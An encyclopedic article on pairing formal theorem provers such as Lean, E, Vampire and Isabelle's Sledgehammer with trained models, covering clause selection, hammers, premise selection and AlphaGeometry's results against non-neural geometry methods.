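# Formal theorem provers combined with learned models

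## What a theorem prover can establish and a trained model cannot

A theorem prover is a computer program that checks or finds proofs of statements in a formal logic. A formal logic is a language whose grammar and rules are exact enough for a machine to decide whether each step of an argument follows from the steps before it. Mathematicians use theorem provers to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that software or hardware meets its specification.

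A trained model, by contrast, is a neural network whose internal numbers, often billions of them, have been adjusted until its outputs fit a large set of examples. It turns each new input into whatever output those numbers make likely. Language models produce both chatbot answers and mathematical arguments this way. Many of the arguments are correct, but no step in the process guarantees that any particular one is. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code for a theorem prover attached. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with such code. That is a low rate, but those three papers looked like all the others until someone found the error.

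Researchers are interested in combining trained models with theorem provers because a model can quickly generate any number of candidate arguments, and a prover can separate the valid ones from the rest.

### A Lean proof, line by line

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is a proof assistant, meaning that a person or a model writes the proof and the machine checks it. Its users have built a shared library called Mathlib. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Anyone can cite a Mathlib theorem in a new proof without proving it again.

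A Lean proof can also be tiny. Tanimoto (2025), in *Introduzione a Lean*, teaches beginners with a three-line proof about propositions p, q and r. With everyday words in place of the letters, it becomes:

```
theorem road (rain wet slippery : Prop)
    (a : rain → wet) (b : wet → slippery) (c : rain) : slippery := by
  apply b
  apply a
  exact c
```

The first two lines, up to `:=`, are the formal statement, the exact sentence in logic that the proof must establish. For a program, the formal statement describes what the program must do and is usually called the specification. The word `road` is only a label for the theorem. `Prop` is Lean's term for a proposition, so the first pair of brackets introduces three propositions. Lean does not interpret their names. The second line lists three hypotheses: `a`, that if it rains the road is wet; `b`, that if the road is wet it is slippery; and `c`,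 that it rains. The conclusion, after the last bracket, is that the road is slippery.

Each of the proof's three lines is a tactic, a command that carries out one step and leaves any remaining goals to be proved. The proof works backwards from the conclusion, so the first goal is `slippery`. Hypothesis `b` is that `wet` implies `slippery`, so `apply b` changes the goal to `wet`. In the same way, `apply a` changes the goal from `wet` to `rain`. Hypothesis `c` is `rain`, so `exact c` closes the last goal. If the first two tactics were swapped, Lean would stop immediately with an error, because the conclusion of `a` is `wet` and the goal at that point is `slippery`.

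As the tactics run, they build a single expression called the proof term, which for this theorem is `b (a c)`. Applying `a` to `c` gives a proof of `wet`, and applying `b` to that proof gives a proof of `slippery`. Lean passes the term to its kernel, the small part of the system that must accept every proof, and the kernel checks that the term proves the statement. In *Lean*, their MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put the reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. The kernel never processes the tactics themselves, so even a large, carelessly written tactic can normally do no worse than build a term that the kernel rejects. The same holds for a language model that writes tactics, which is largely why an unreliable model works so well with a proof assistant.

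Not every proof assistant needs to store proof terms, as Paulson (2026) points out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* In the half-century-old design that Paulson prefers, the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create an object of type "theorem", so any such object must have come from a valid derivation.

An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Freer and Subramanian list three standard axioms in Lean. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Another makes any two related objects equal in a quotient, the construction that groups related objects together. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any nonempty type without specifying which. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, and for `road` the list is empty.

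The same command exposes missing proofs. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author state a theorem now and prove it later. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) introduces it with the theorem that 2 equals 2 and warns that `sorry` closes any goal, so it would also work for 2 equals 3. Lean treats each `sorry` as an extra axiom. The Lean reference manual explains that this axiom appears in the list even when the theorem's own proof looks finished and the `sorry` is in a lemma it depends on only indirectly.

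A checker is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement. The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean: the kernel, the compiler that produced the running kernel, the hardware, the definitions and the statement. Designers keep the kernel small so that people can inspect it, but even small programs have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts a short spike of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026.

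### What different provers can express

Lean can express almost any mathematics, but that generality makes more work for its users. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an essay from the software verification company Galois, explains that more restricted logics are easier to automate.

An automated prover searches for the whole proof without human help. One kind, the SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), accepts only questions written in a simple logical language. It decides whether a set of constraints over numbers, truth values and similar data can all hold at once. A user proves a claim by having the solver search for a counterexample. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Lean with the claim that, for every natural number x, if x < 2 then x + 3 < 5. To prove this with an SMT solver, the user enters two constraints, x < 2 and x +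 3 ≥ 5. The second forces x to be at least 2, so no number satisfies both. The solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, so the claim holds for every x. If the user changes the hypothesis to x < 3, the solver returns the counterexample x = 2, for which x + 3 is exactly 5.

People can use an SMT solver without writing a proof. Galois reports that Amazon's cloud business runs one a billion times a day to check access rules for its storage service. According to slides from Lean (2026), Z3, an SMT solver that de Moura built before Lean, helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects but was brittle for whole programs, where a minor edit to the code could break a proof that had worked before. Lean began as an attempt to combine this kind of automation with proofs that people write.

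Other automated provers, such as Vampire, work in first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" and lets users supply their own axioms. A user can write down the laws of an algebraic structure and ask whether another law follows from them. A complete search will eventually find a proof if the law follows, but may run forever without an answer if it doesn't. In practice, even a proof that exists may take too long to find, because the number of possible steps grows very rapidly as axioms and known facts accumulate.

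Proof assistants have the richest languages and have traditionally needed the most human help. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. The boundaries between types of prover are not entirely sharp, because a proof assistant can contain automated provers as tactics or check their results afterwards. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) describes a project to determine which of 4,694 algebraic laws for a single binary operation imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. People, the automated prover Vampire and solvers for pure true-or-false constraints contributed answers, and Lean verified them all.

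### What testing leaves open

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43 and 47. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41², although anyone judging by the first forty results would expect another prime. Writing the formula as n(n + 1) + 41 shows why, since at n = 40 it becomes 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41. Algebra also settles infinitely many further cases, because if n = 41k for any whole number k from 1 upwards, the value is 41 × (41k² + k + 1), which is never prime.

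Even extensive testing can leave a mathematical question open. According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. When Paulson wrote about the conjecture in July 2026, extensive testing had found no exception, but nobody had proved it.

Software testers can rarely go through inputs in order, so they draw them at random. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

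That bound is good enough for many purposes, but a service that handles a million requests a day could have a failure rate just under it and fail about 300 times daily. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. If a program fails on a single 64-bit input, the chance that 10,000 random draws include that input is below one in a quadrillion.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Someone who tested n² + n + 41 on ten thousand random choices of n from 0 to 39 would get a prime every time and would not discover that the next value, n = 40, gives a composite number. This weakness matters most for trained models, because users ask them questions unlike the test questions and attackers look for such questions.

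A proof covers every input its statement mentions, including those nobody would think to try. Freer and Subramanian give an example from cryptography. A one-time pad encrypts a message by comparing each bit with the corresponding bit of a secret key, giving 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Encrypting twice with the same key should return the original message. For 128-bit messages there are 2²⁵⁶ combinations of message and key, far too many to test. The Lean proof considers the message bit and the key bit at an arbitrary position in a message of arbitrary length. These two bits have four possible combinations, and a trivial calculation settles each, so the theorem holds for all messages of all lengths.

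Testing is still useful after a proof. Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, exists both as a 1,700-line Lean model and as a 15,700-line production program in the programming language Rust. Freer and Subramanian report that the Lean work uncovered four bugs that testing had missed. Amazon still runs 100 million tests a night to compare the two versions. These tests are worthwhile because the theorems are about the Lean model rather than the Rust program that customers use.

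### Checking without trusting the author

Mathematicians have always relied on results they have not checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can check every theorem that a piece of work depends on, and so mathematicians rely on reputation and refereeing. Anyone can recheck a formal proof on another machine and with another checker, without relying on the author's reputation.

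That is a large gain when the author is a language model, which has no relevant reputation. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For such proofs it recommends comparator, a tool that starts from the reader's own copy of the statement. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through a kernel, and checks that it proves the reader's statement.

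Checking is also far cheaper than finding. Mathlib is the work of hundreds of people since 2017. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one of the newer checkers goes through the entire library in about 100 seconds, using eight parallel threads. (For the enormous developments that models now produce, de Moura regards speed as a real concern again.)

Fast automatic checking can make an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of a certain theorem once in a thousand attempts. The model would be of little use if a reader had to find the correct proof among 999 incorrect ones, but a theorem prover's kernel can check every attempt automatically. After 3,000 independent attempts, there is about a 95% chance that at least one proof is correct, and the kernel will identify it.

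In practice models do better than blind repetition, because Lean's error messages show where an attempt went wrong. In the loop Galois describes, the model writes a proof, runs Lean, reads the errors, revises and tries again. In Galois's 2025 experiment, the model got through about half of an old research paper, with a good deal of supervision and probably more slowly than an expert working by hand. Progress since then has been quick. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recounts that in February 2026 a colleague suggested using language models to formalize their joint papers, and that two were in Lean within a month.

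A failed proof search establishes much less than a proof does, because the statement may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove. Many questions that models answer well also have no formal statement. For example, nobody has defined in logic what makes a photograph a photograph of a cat, so the only evidence that a model sorts such photographs correctly is its statistical record.

### Four ways of combining the two

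A model can steer a prover's search, for instance by premise selection, which means choosing the few facts from a large library that are likely to help prove the current goal. It can write proofs, or programs together with their proofs, for a proof assistant to check. It can also translate ordinary language into a formal language (autoformalization) so that a solver can answer the question. Or a prover can be applied to the network itself, treating it as a long piece of arithmetic and proving, for example, that no input within a certain range produces a certain output. The consequences of a model's mistakes depend on the arrangement. Bad steering wastes time, as does an incorrect proof, which the proof assistant will reject. A bad translation does more harm because the solver then correctly answers the wrong question. When a prover is used to check the network itself, the purpose is to find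 the network's mistakes.

### What no prover settles

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but people must judge whether it is the statement they wanted. Naskręcki illustrates this with the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A careless or evasive translation might assume that p is prime and that p equals 4, then conclude that p is odd. No such p exists, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts it. The only remedy is to read the statement and every definition it uses. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation for checking the formal versions of Taylor's own papers. Other projects can take much more work to check. In the Galois project, definitions made up more than 60% of the code, and a full audit would have been arduous.

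A theorem establishes its conclusion only under its hypotheses. The theorem `road` establishes that the road is slippery if hypotheses `a`, `b` and `c` hold. It remains true in a drought, and someone has to look at the road to find out whether the hypotheses hold. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn notes that a theorem about a program requires trust only in the kernel, but anyone who extends it to the compiled program's behaviour must also trust the compiler. Claims about physical systems need further assumptions. A proof that a car's braking software always stops the car within forty metres must assume some minimum friction between tyre and road. On ice that assumption is false, even though the proof is still correct.

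## Learned guidance inside automated provers for Mizar and Isabelle

In the oldest way of combining a trained model with a theorem prover, the model only influences where the prover searches, and the prover does all the proving. Much of this work used the libraries of the proof assistants Isabelle and Mizar. By 2023, researchers had spent twenty years turning Mizar's theorems into problems for automated provers and training models on the resulting proofs.

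### The given-clause loop

The strongest automated provers for first-order logic, such as E and Vampire, work by contradiction. The prover negates the goal, adds it to the axioms and rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is a list of simple statements joined by "or", some of them negated, so "if it rains, the road is wet" becomes "not rain, or wet". The theorem about the slippery road from the previous section gives four clauses, the last of which is the negated goal:

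```
1.  not rain, or wet
2.  not wet, or slippery
3.  rain
4.  not slippery
```

All four clauses start in a set of unprocessed clauses. In each round the prover picks one of them, the given clause, moves it to a set of processed clauses and tries to combine it with each clause already there. Two clauses combine if one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. The prover cancels that pair, joins what remains into a new clause and adds it to the unprocessed set.

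Suppose the prover always picks the shortest clause, and the oldest one in a tie. It picks clause 3 and then clause 4, which have nothing to cancel. Next it picks clause 1, which combines with clause 3 to give "wet". The prover picks "wet" because it is now the shortest, but can't combine it with anything while clause 2 is unprocessed. It then picks clause 2 and gets three new clauses: "slippery", "not wet" and "not rain, or slippery". It picks "slippery", which cancels against clause 4 and leaves an empty clause. An empty clause is a contradiction, so the negated goal was false and the road is slippery.

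The proof never used "not wet" or "not rain, or slippery". Two useless clauses do no harm, but Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, according to *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025). Some axioms also produce clauses forever. If the road problem included "0 is even" and "if n is even, so is n + 2", the prover could keep deriving that 2, 4, 6 and so on are even without getting any closer to a proof about the road.

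Provers mostly pick short clauses but occasionally take the oldest one, so that they eventually process every clause. In *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*, Schulz (2026) measured how much the order of selection matters in E, Schulz's own prover. The baseline picked ten clauses by size and then one by age, and it solved 8,600 of 19,351 problems from TPTP, a standard collection for testing automated provers. Schulz then changed only the measure of size, counting an expression taken from the goal as a single symbol regardless of its length, and E solved 9,010.

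### Learning which clause to pick

People designed E's usual clause-selection rules by hand. ENIGMA, an extension of E, learns from earlier proofs instead. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) explains how a successful search provides training data. The clauses that E selected and that ended up in the proof are positive examples, and the other selected clauses are negative examples. A model trained on both scores each new clause, and E takes roughly half of its given clauses from the model's ranking and the rest from its usual rules. The guided prover then finds new proofs, which go into the next round of training. The team ran this loop for months and trained on more than three million proofs.

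A model that takes too long to evaluate each clause can lose more time than its guidance saves. ENIGMA's most accurate model is a graph neural network, which uses a graph of the connections between clauses, terms and symbols and ignores the symbols' names. It is slow, so faster filters run first. In one search, for a theorem about the closure of the rational numbers in an interval, E generated about 400,000 clauses. The filters held back or removed all but 125,489, the network scored those, and E selected 4,883. The proof has 359 steps.

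### From a library to a proof: hammers

A prover also needs a manageable set of facts to start from, and a large library contains tens of thousands. A hammer is a tool inside a proof assistant that selects facts to use as premises, translates them and the goal into the simpler logic of outside provers, runs those provers, and uses any proof they find to build one that the proof assistant accepts.

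Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which dates from 2006, was the first hammer. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow, 2025) illustrates how it works. Suppose Sledgehammer selects 512 facts and the external prover E finds a proof that uses three of them. Sledgehammer reruns E on smaller subsets and finds that two facts are enough. It then usually discards E's proof and passes the two facts to Metis, a weaker prover inside Isabelle, which has to prove the goal again with Isabelle's kernel checking every step. This means users don't have to trust E or the translation.

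Sometimes the outside prover finds a proof but the attempt to rebuild it fails. Bartl and colleagues describe a geometry goal that an outside prover had proved from four facts, while Metis ran out of time on the same four. Once Metis was given the points to substitute for the variables, it took 50 milliseconds. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) presents a hammer for Lean that sends goals to an SMT solver. Of 754 goals from program verification, it settled 709 when the solver's answers were trusted without a checked proof, and it produced proofs that Lean's kernel accepted for 693.

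### Results from 2023

Jakubův and colleagues (2023) used a Mizar library of 57,897 theorems. Their system chose premises partly by finding earlier theorems similar to the goal and collecting the facts used in their proofs. A graph neural network then reranked the candidates, which in one comparison raised the number of theorems proved from 870 to 1,089. With no human help and 420 seconds per theorem, a schedule of 95 short runs proved 58.4% of the theorems held back from training. Ten years earlier, *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013) had reported 40.6%. In 2014 Josef Urban, a member of the 2023 team, offered to bet up to €10,000 that the figure would reach 60% within a decade, and the team regards that bet as largely won.

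The better-known figure of 75% counts every theorem that any version of the system proved during about a year and a half of experiments, including attempts that started from the premises of the human proof. No single run could reach that figure, and the best single method proved about 60% in two minutes when given the human premises.

*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to choose premises for Isabelle. In the first stage, the network converts the goal and every available fact into lists of numbers and keeps the 1,024 facts whose lists are most similar to the goal's. This is fast because the lists for the facts can be stored in advance. In the second stage, it processes the goal together with one fact at a time and estimates how likely that fact is to help, which is slower but more accurate. Isabelle then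 tries its own tactics, without any outside provers, using the top fact, the top two, the top four and so on, for two seconds each.

On 1,000 theorems from PISA, a benchmark drawn from a large archive of Isabelle proofs, Magnushammer proved 59.5% and Sledgehammer 38.3%. It is hard to compare them with equal computing resources because Mikuła and colleagues could only approximate how much Sledgehammer uses. Three quarters of Magnushammer's 4.4 million training examples came from proofs that Sledgehammer had generated. But Magnushammer outperformed Sledgehammer even when trained on only 4,000 examples, so the size of the dataset does not explain the result.

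### Reinforcement learning of clause selection

ENIGMA worked best alongside E's hand-written rules. Suda's 2025 system uses a network alone to select clauses in Vampire. It trains the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, here its choices of clause. Nobody knows during a search which choices are good, so Suda assigns rewards after Vampire finds a proof. For each point at which Vampire had to choose, the waiting clauses that later appeared in the proof get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

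The network gives each waiting clause C a score l(C). The scores define a probability of picking C:

P(C) = exp(l(C)) / Σ exp(l(D)), where the sum runs over all waiting clauses D.

A clause that scores 1 higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Training adjusts the network to increase log P(C) for rewarded clauses. In actual use, Vampire takes the highest-scoring clause instead of making a random draw.

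With about ten seconds per problem, the guided Vampire solved 20% more unseen TPTP problems than its default strategy. On problems that both versions solved, the guided one picked 5.5 times fewer clauses on average, and its network used about a third of the computing. A longer training run also proved 49 problems that no prover had solved before, which is unusual for a change to a single strategy.

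Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, applied the method to problems exported from proof assistants. For 5,000 Mizar test problems, Vampire received the premises used in the human proofs. Its default strategy solved 1,543 of them, and the guided strategy solved 3,101. On 5,000 Isabelle problems the gain was smaller, from 2,178 to 2,715.

A model trained on one library generally made Vampire do worse on the others than it did with no model. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle the way each library's statements are translated into clauses, and learn little about proving in general. Results from 2023 were more encouraging: on 13,370 theorems from new Mizar articles, more than half of them with new terminology, ENIGMA proved 5,934 and plain E proved 3,751. The two findings are compatible because the new articles belonged to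 the same library as the training data and went through the same translation. A single model trained on all the collections for 17 days nearly matched the specialized models.

The gain also shrinks when provers run a portfolio, a schedule of many different search strategies. Provers are strongest in this setting, and serious users rely on it, but other strategies in the portfolio would have solved some of the problems that a learned strategy solves. Adding learned strategies to a TPTP portfolio improved its results by 12.2% at around ten seconds, but by only 4.1% after the full schedule, which takes about half an hour. For a hammer, the gain at ten seconds matters more because a person is usually waiting for the answer.

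### Hammers for Lean

Lean had no general-purpose hammer until 2025. Its types can depend on values (the type of lists of length n, for example), which makes its statements hard to translate into simpler logics. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer, with a premise selector trained on Mathlib. On 500 theorems kept out of training, LeanHammer proved 16.9% with no premises, 33.3% with its best selector, and 43.0% with the premises used in the human proofs. A perfect selector would therefore have added only about ten percentage points. Many of the remaining theorems failed in translation, or needed induction or arithmetic that the provers could not do.

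*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) addresses proof reconstruction. Its tool, Vampire-Hammer, rebuilds Vampire's proof in Lean step by step, so no weaker prover has to find the proof again. With a limit of ten seconds per theorem, it proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems, or 49%. It has no premise selector yet and was given the facts used in the original proofs, so the closest comparison is LeanHammer's 43.0%, although that result comes from a different test.

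In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a language model searches for an Isabelle proof, and if the search fails, the system passes the most promising unfinished goals to Sledgehammer. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tactics extracted from language models raised the success rate of CoqHammer, the hammer for the proof assistant Rocq, by 23.87%.

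### Why a bad choice costs only time

The model's score determines when the prover processes a clause, but it is not part of the proof. Whatever the scores, the prover derives new clauses by the same rules from the same axioms and negated goal. In one of Suda's experiments, a network with random, untrained weights guided the first round. Vampire still proved some easy problems, and those proofs were good enough to train a network that eventually beat the default strategy.

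Premise selection is similarly safe because every fact in the library already has a proof. If the model leaves out a fact that the goal needs, the hammer finds no proof. Invented facts are also harmless in the system described in *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025), where a language model can suggest lemmas to Sledgehammer, which ignores any that do not exist.

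Bad guidance makes the prover miss proofs that it would otherwise have found in time, as happened with the models trained on the wrong library. A model that permanently discarded clauses could even make a proof impossible to find. ENIGMA avoids this by moving doubtful clauses to a "freezer", from which E can retrieve them if it runs out of others.

### Proofs that need a new idea

Guided provers can use the facts they are given in surprisingly inventive ways. Proving that for every n there is a larger prime requires a suitable number to work with, and ENIGMA found the classic choice, n! + 1, in six seconds. The 328 facts it had received already included the factorial function.

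Another of the 2023 examples depended on a lemma already in the library. The theorem is that if a prime m divides the nth Fibonacci number, and n is also prime, then m divides no smaller Fibonacci number. The human proof in Mizar uses induction and takes 122 lines, and the provers could not reproduce it. However, the premise selector found a lemma stating that the greatest common divisor of the kth and nth Fibonacci numbers is the Fibonacci number at position gcd(k, n). If n is prime and k is a smaller positive number, that position is 1, and the first Fibonacci number is 1. The two numbers therefore share no prime factor, and the theorem follows. If the lemma had not been in the library, the system would have had to generate it, which it is not trained to do, since its models only rank statements that the prover has already derived or that somebody has already proved.

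For this reason hammers do best at filling gaps in an argument that a person has laid out. *Hammering Higher Order Set Theory* (2025) reports that calls to automated provers could replace more than half the text of the formal proofs in one development of set theory, where the definitions and main lemmas were already in place. Replacing as much text as possible produced 3,401 problems, which are roughly at the limit of what current provers can solve. According to Schulz, the equational prover Twee now adds definitions of its own, but only for certain patterns that often prove useful.

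## AlphaGeometry's pairing of a language model with a deduction engine

The guided provers in the previous section ranked existing statements. In geometry that is often not enough, because many proofs depend on a point or line missing from the problem statement. AlphaGeometry, a system from Google DeepMind and New York University, uses a language model to propose these additions, called auxiliary constructions, and a rule-based engine to perform every step of deduction. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the system in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*.

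### The loop on an isosceles triangle

Suppose we want to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. AlphaGeometry has its own small language for such problems, with nine kinds of statement. The premise is `cong a b a c`, meaning that segments AB and AC are equally long. The goal is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle from line BA to line BC equals the angle from line CB to line CA.

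The engine works forwards from the premises, using fixed if-then rules and algebra. One rule, for example, is that two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel. For the algebra, the engine takes logarithms of every equation between ratios of lengths, which makes the equations linear, and combines them by Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations. Suppose four lengths satisfy a : b = b : c and d : c = a : d. Taking logarithms gives log a + log c = 2 log b and log a + log c = 2 log d, so b = d. The engine handles angles similarly, with the direction of each line as an unknown. It alternates between the rules and the algebra, applying each to the other's results, until neither produces anything new. This usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

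For the isosceles triangle, the engine runs out of new statements before it reaches the goal. The language model then receives the problem as text and proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC. When the engine runs again, it can use BD = DC and the fact that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, so their angles at B and C are equal. Because D lies on BC, these are the angles in the goal.

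Harder problems need several constructions, so the search keeps up to 512 sequences of constructions and extends them for up to 16 rounds. Adding a useless point wastes time but doesn't invalidate the proof. For example, any two points have a midpoint, so drawing one assumes nothing new about the triangle.

### Training data without human proofs

Very few geometry proofs existed in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their program drew nearly a billion random figures. For each one, the engine derived everything it could and recorded which earlier statements each conclusion came from. Tracing a conclusion backwards gives a proof and the premises it needs.

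The trace also shows which constructions were auxiliary. In one figure, the engine proved that line HA is perpendicular to line BC. A person could construct A, B, C and H without drawing two other points, D and E, but the proof uses both. The training example therefore leaves D and E out of the problem and makes constructing them part of the proof. From millions of such examples, the model learns which extra points tend to help with which goals.

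Generating the training data took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which had auxiliary constructions. None of the test problems was among these theorems. The network has 151 million parameters, which is small for a language model. It trained first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions. A version that skipped the first stage solved 21 test problems instead of 25, which suggests that a model picks better auxiliary points if it has also learned what the engine can derive without them.

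### From 25 of 30 to 42 of 50

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 test problems set since 2000 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. Based on contestants' scores, an average gold medallist would have solved an estimated 25.9. The comparison is rough, partly because the contestants read the problems in ordinary language while AlphaGeometry received translations made by hand.

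*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems (84%), compared with 27 for the first version. The 50 problems are translations of all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The system's language cannot express six of them, so AlphaGeometry 2 failed on only two that it could attempt. It was also part of the system with which Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO.

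The new version has a larger model based on Google's Gemini, several searches that share the facts they prove, and an engine that is more than 300 times faster. The engine also accepts two names for the same point. This helps when, for example, the goal is to show that the intersection X of lines a and b lies on a certain circle. The model can propose a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X′ is the intersection of a and b, so it is the same point as X, and X is on the circle.

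Other groups soon matched or passed these scores with similar designs. TongGeometry, the system in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), solved all 30 problems of the original test, as did AlphaGeometry 2. On the 50-problem set, Seed-Geometry, the geometry part of ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025), solved 43, and InternGeometry solved 44. According to *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), InternGeometry's language model proposes intermediate claims as well as constructions, and revises its plan after each result from the engine. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on only 100,000 synthetic problems solved 22 of 30 problems.

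By then, a high score no longer required the engine. As *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts, a Gemini model and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad by writing whole solutions in ordinary language, and human judges had to grade them.

### How much the learned part contributes

In the 2024 experiments, AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 of the 30 problems alone and 25 with the language model, so the model appears to account for 11. Hand-written heuristics can also add extra points to a diagram. Trinh and colleagues tried 18 of them from earlier research, with a computing budget meant to match AlphaGeometry's, and solved 18 problems.

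Some methods need no extra points. The mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published one in 1978 that replaces geometry with coordinates and polynomials. For the isosceles triangle, place B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to 2x − 1 = 0. The base angles are equal if y/x = y/(1 − x), or y(1 − 2x) = 0 after clearing fractions. The left side is −y times 2x − 1, so it must be zero whenever the premise holds, which proves the theorem without a midpoint. Larger problems have many more variables, and the polynomials can become too big for the computer's memory.

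Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours allowed for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* and solved 15, even though they could not translate four of the problems. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds on a laptop. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, solved 21. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solve 27.

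Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* with HAGeo, a system that has no neural network. HAGeo calculates coordinates for the figure and looks for points that lie on a line or circle for no obvious reason. For example, if H is the point where a triangle's altitudes meet, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so HAGeo considers adding it. The program picks at random among such candidates for six rounds, runs the engine, and starts again if there is no proof, up to 4,096 times. It solved 28 of the 30 problems, and even adding random points solved 25.

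| Method | Learned model | Solved of 30 | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine with older heuristics (Trinh and colleagues) | no | 18 | 250 parallel workers, 1.5 hours |
| Engine with Wu's method (Sinha and colleagues) | no | 21 | one laptop, 5 minutes per problem |
| Faster engine with random points (Duan and colleagues) | no | 25 | 64 processor cores, 1.5 hours |
| HAGeo (Duan and colleagues) | no | 28 | 64 processor cores, 1.5 hours |
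| AlphaGeometry (Trinh and colleagues) | yes | 25 | 4 graphics processors per problem and a shared pool of 10,000 CPU workers |

The random-points result is the strongest evidence against the idea that solving 25 of the 30 problems required learned insight, because a fast engine and thousands of random attempts were enough to solve that many. AlphaGeometry's model may still have contributed, since Duan and colleagues used an engine about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. On a larger test of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 263 and AlphaGeometry 177, but AlphaGeometry ran with its original, slower engine and a much narrower search than in 2024. Running AlphaGeometry's model with HAGeo's engine would separate the effect of the model from that of the engine, but Duan and colleagues did not do this.

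They can fairly claim that good heuristics beat random points when the engine is the same. With 2,048 attempts each on the larger test, the heuristics solved 263 problems and random points solved 204. Trinh and colleagues can claim that their model, which had seen no human proofs, beat the heuristics available in 2024. With only thirty problems, though, a difference of two or three is weak evidence for either side.

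AlphaGeometry 2 also depends heavily on the number of attempts. Of the 42 problems it solved, 16 needed only the engine and 26 needed extra points in the diagram. The model's most likely suggestion was enough for two of those 26, and 32 varied suggestions were enough for nine. The rest required a search over sequences of constructions. HAGeo has no published score on all fifty problems, so nobody yet knows how much of AlphaGeometry 2's lead over its predecessor would remain without a network.

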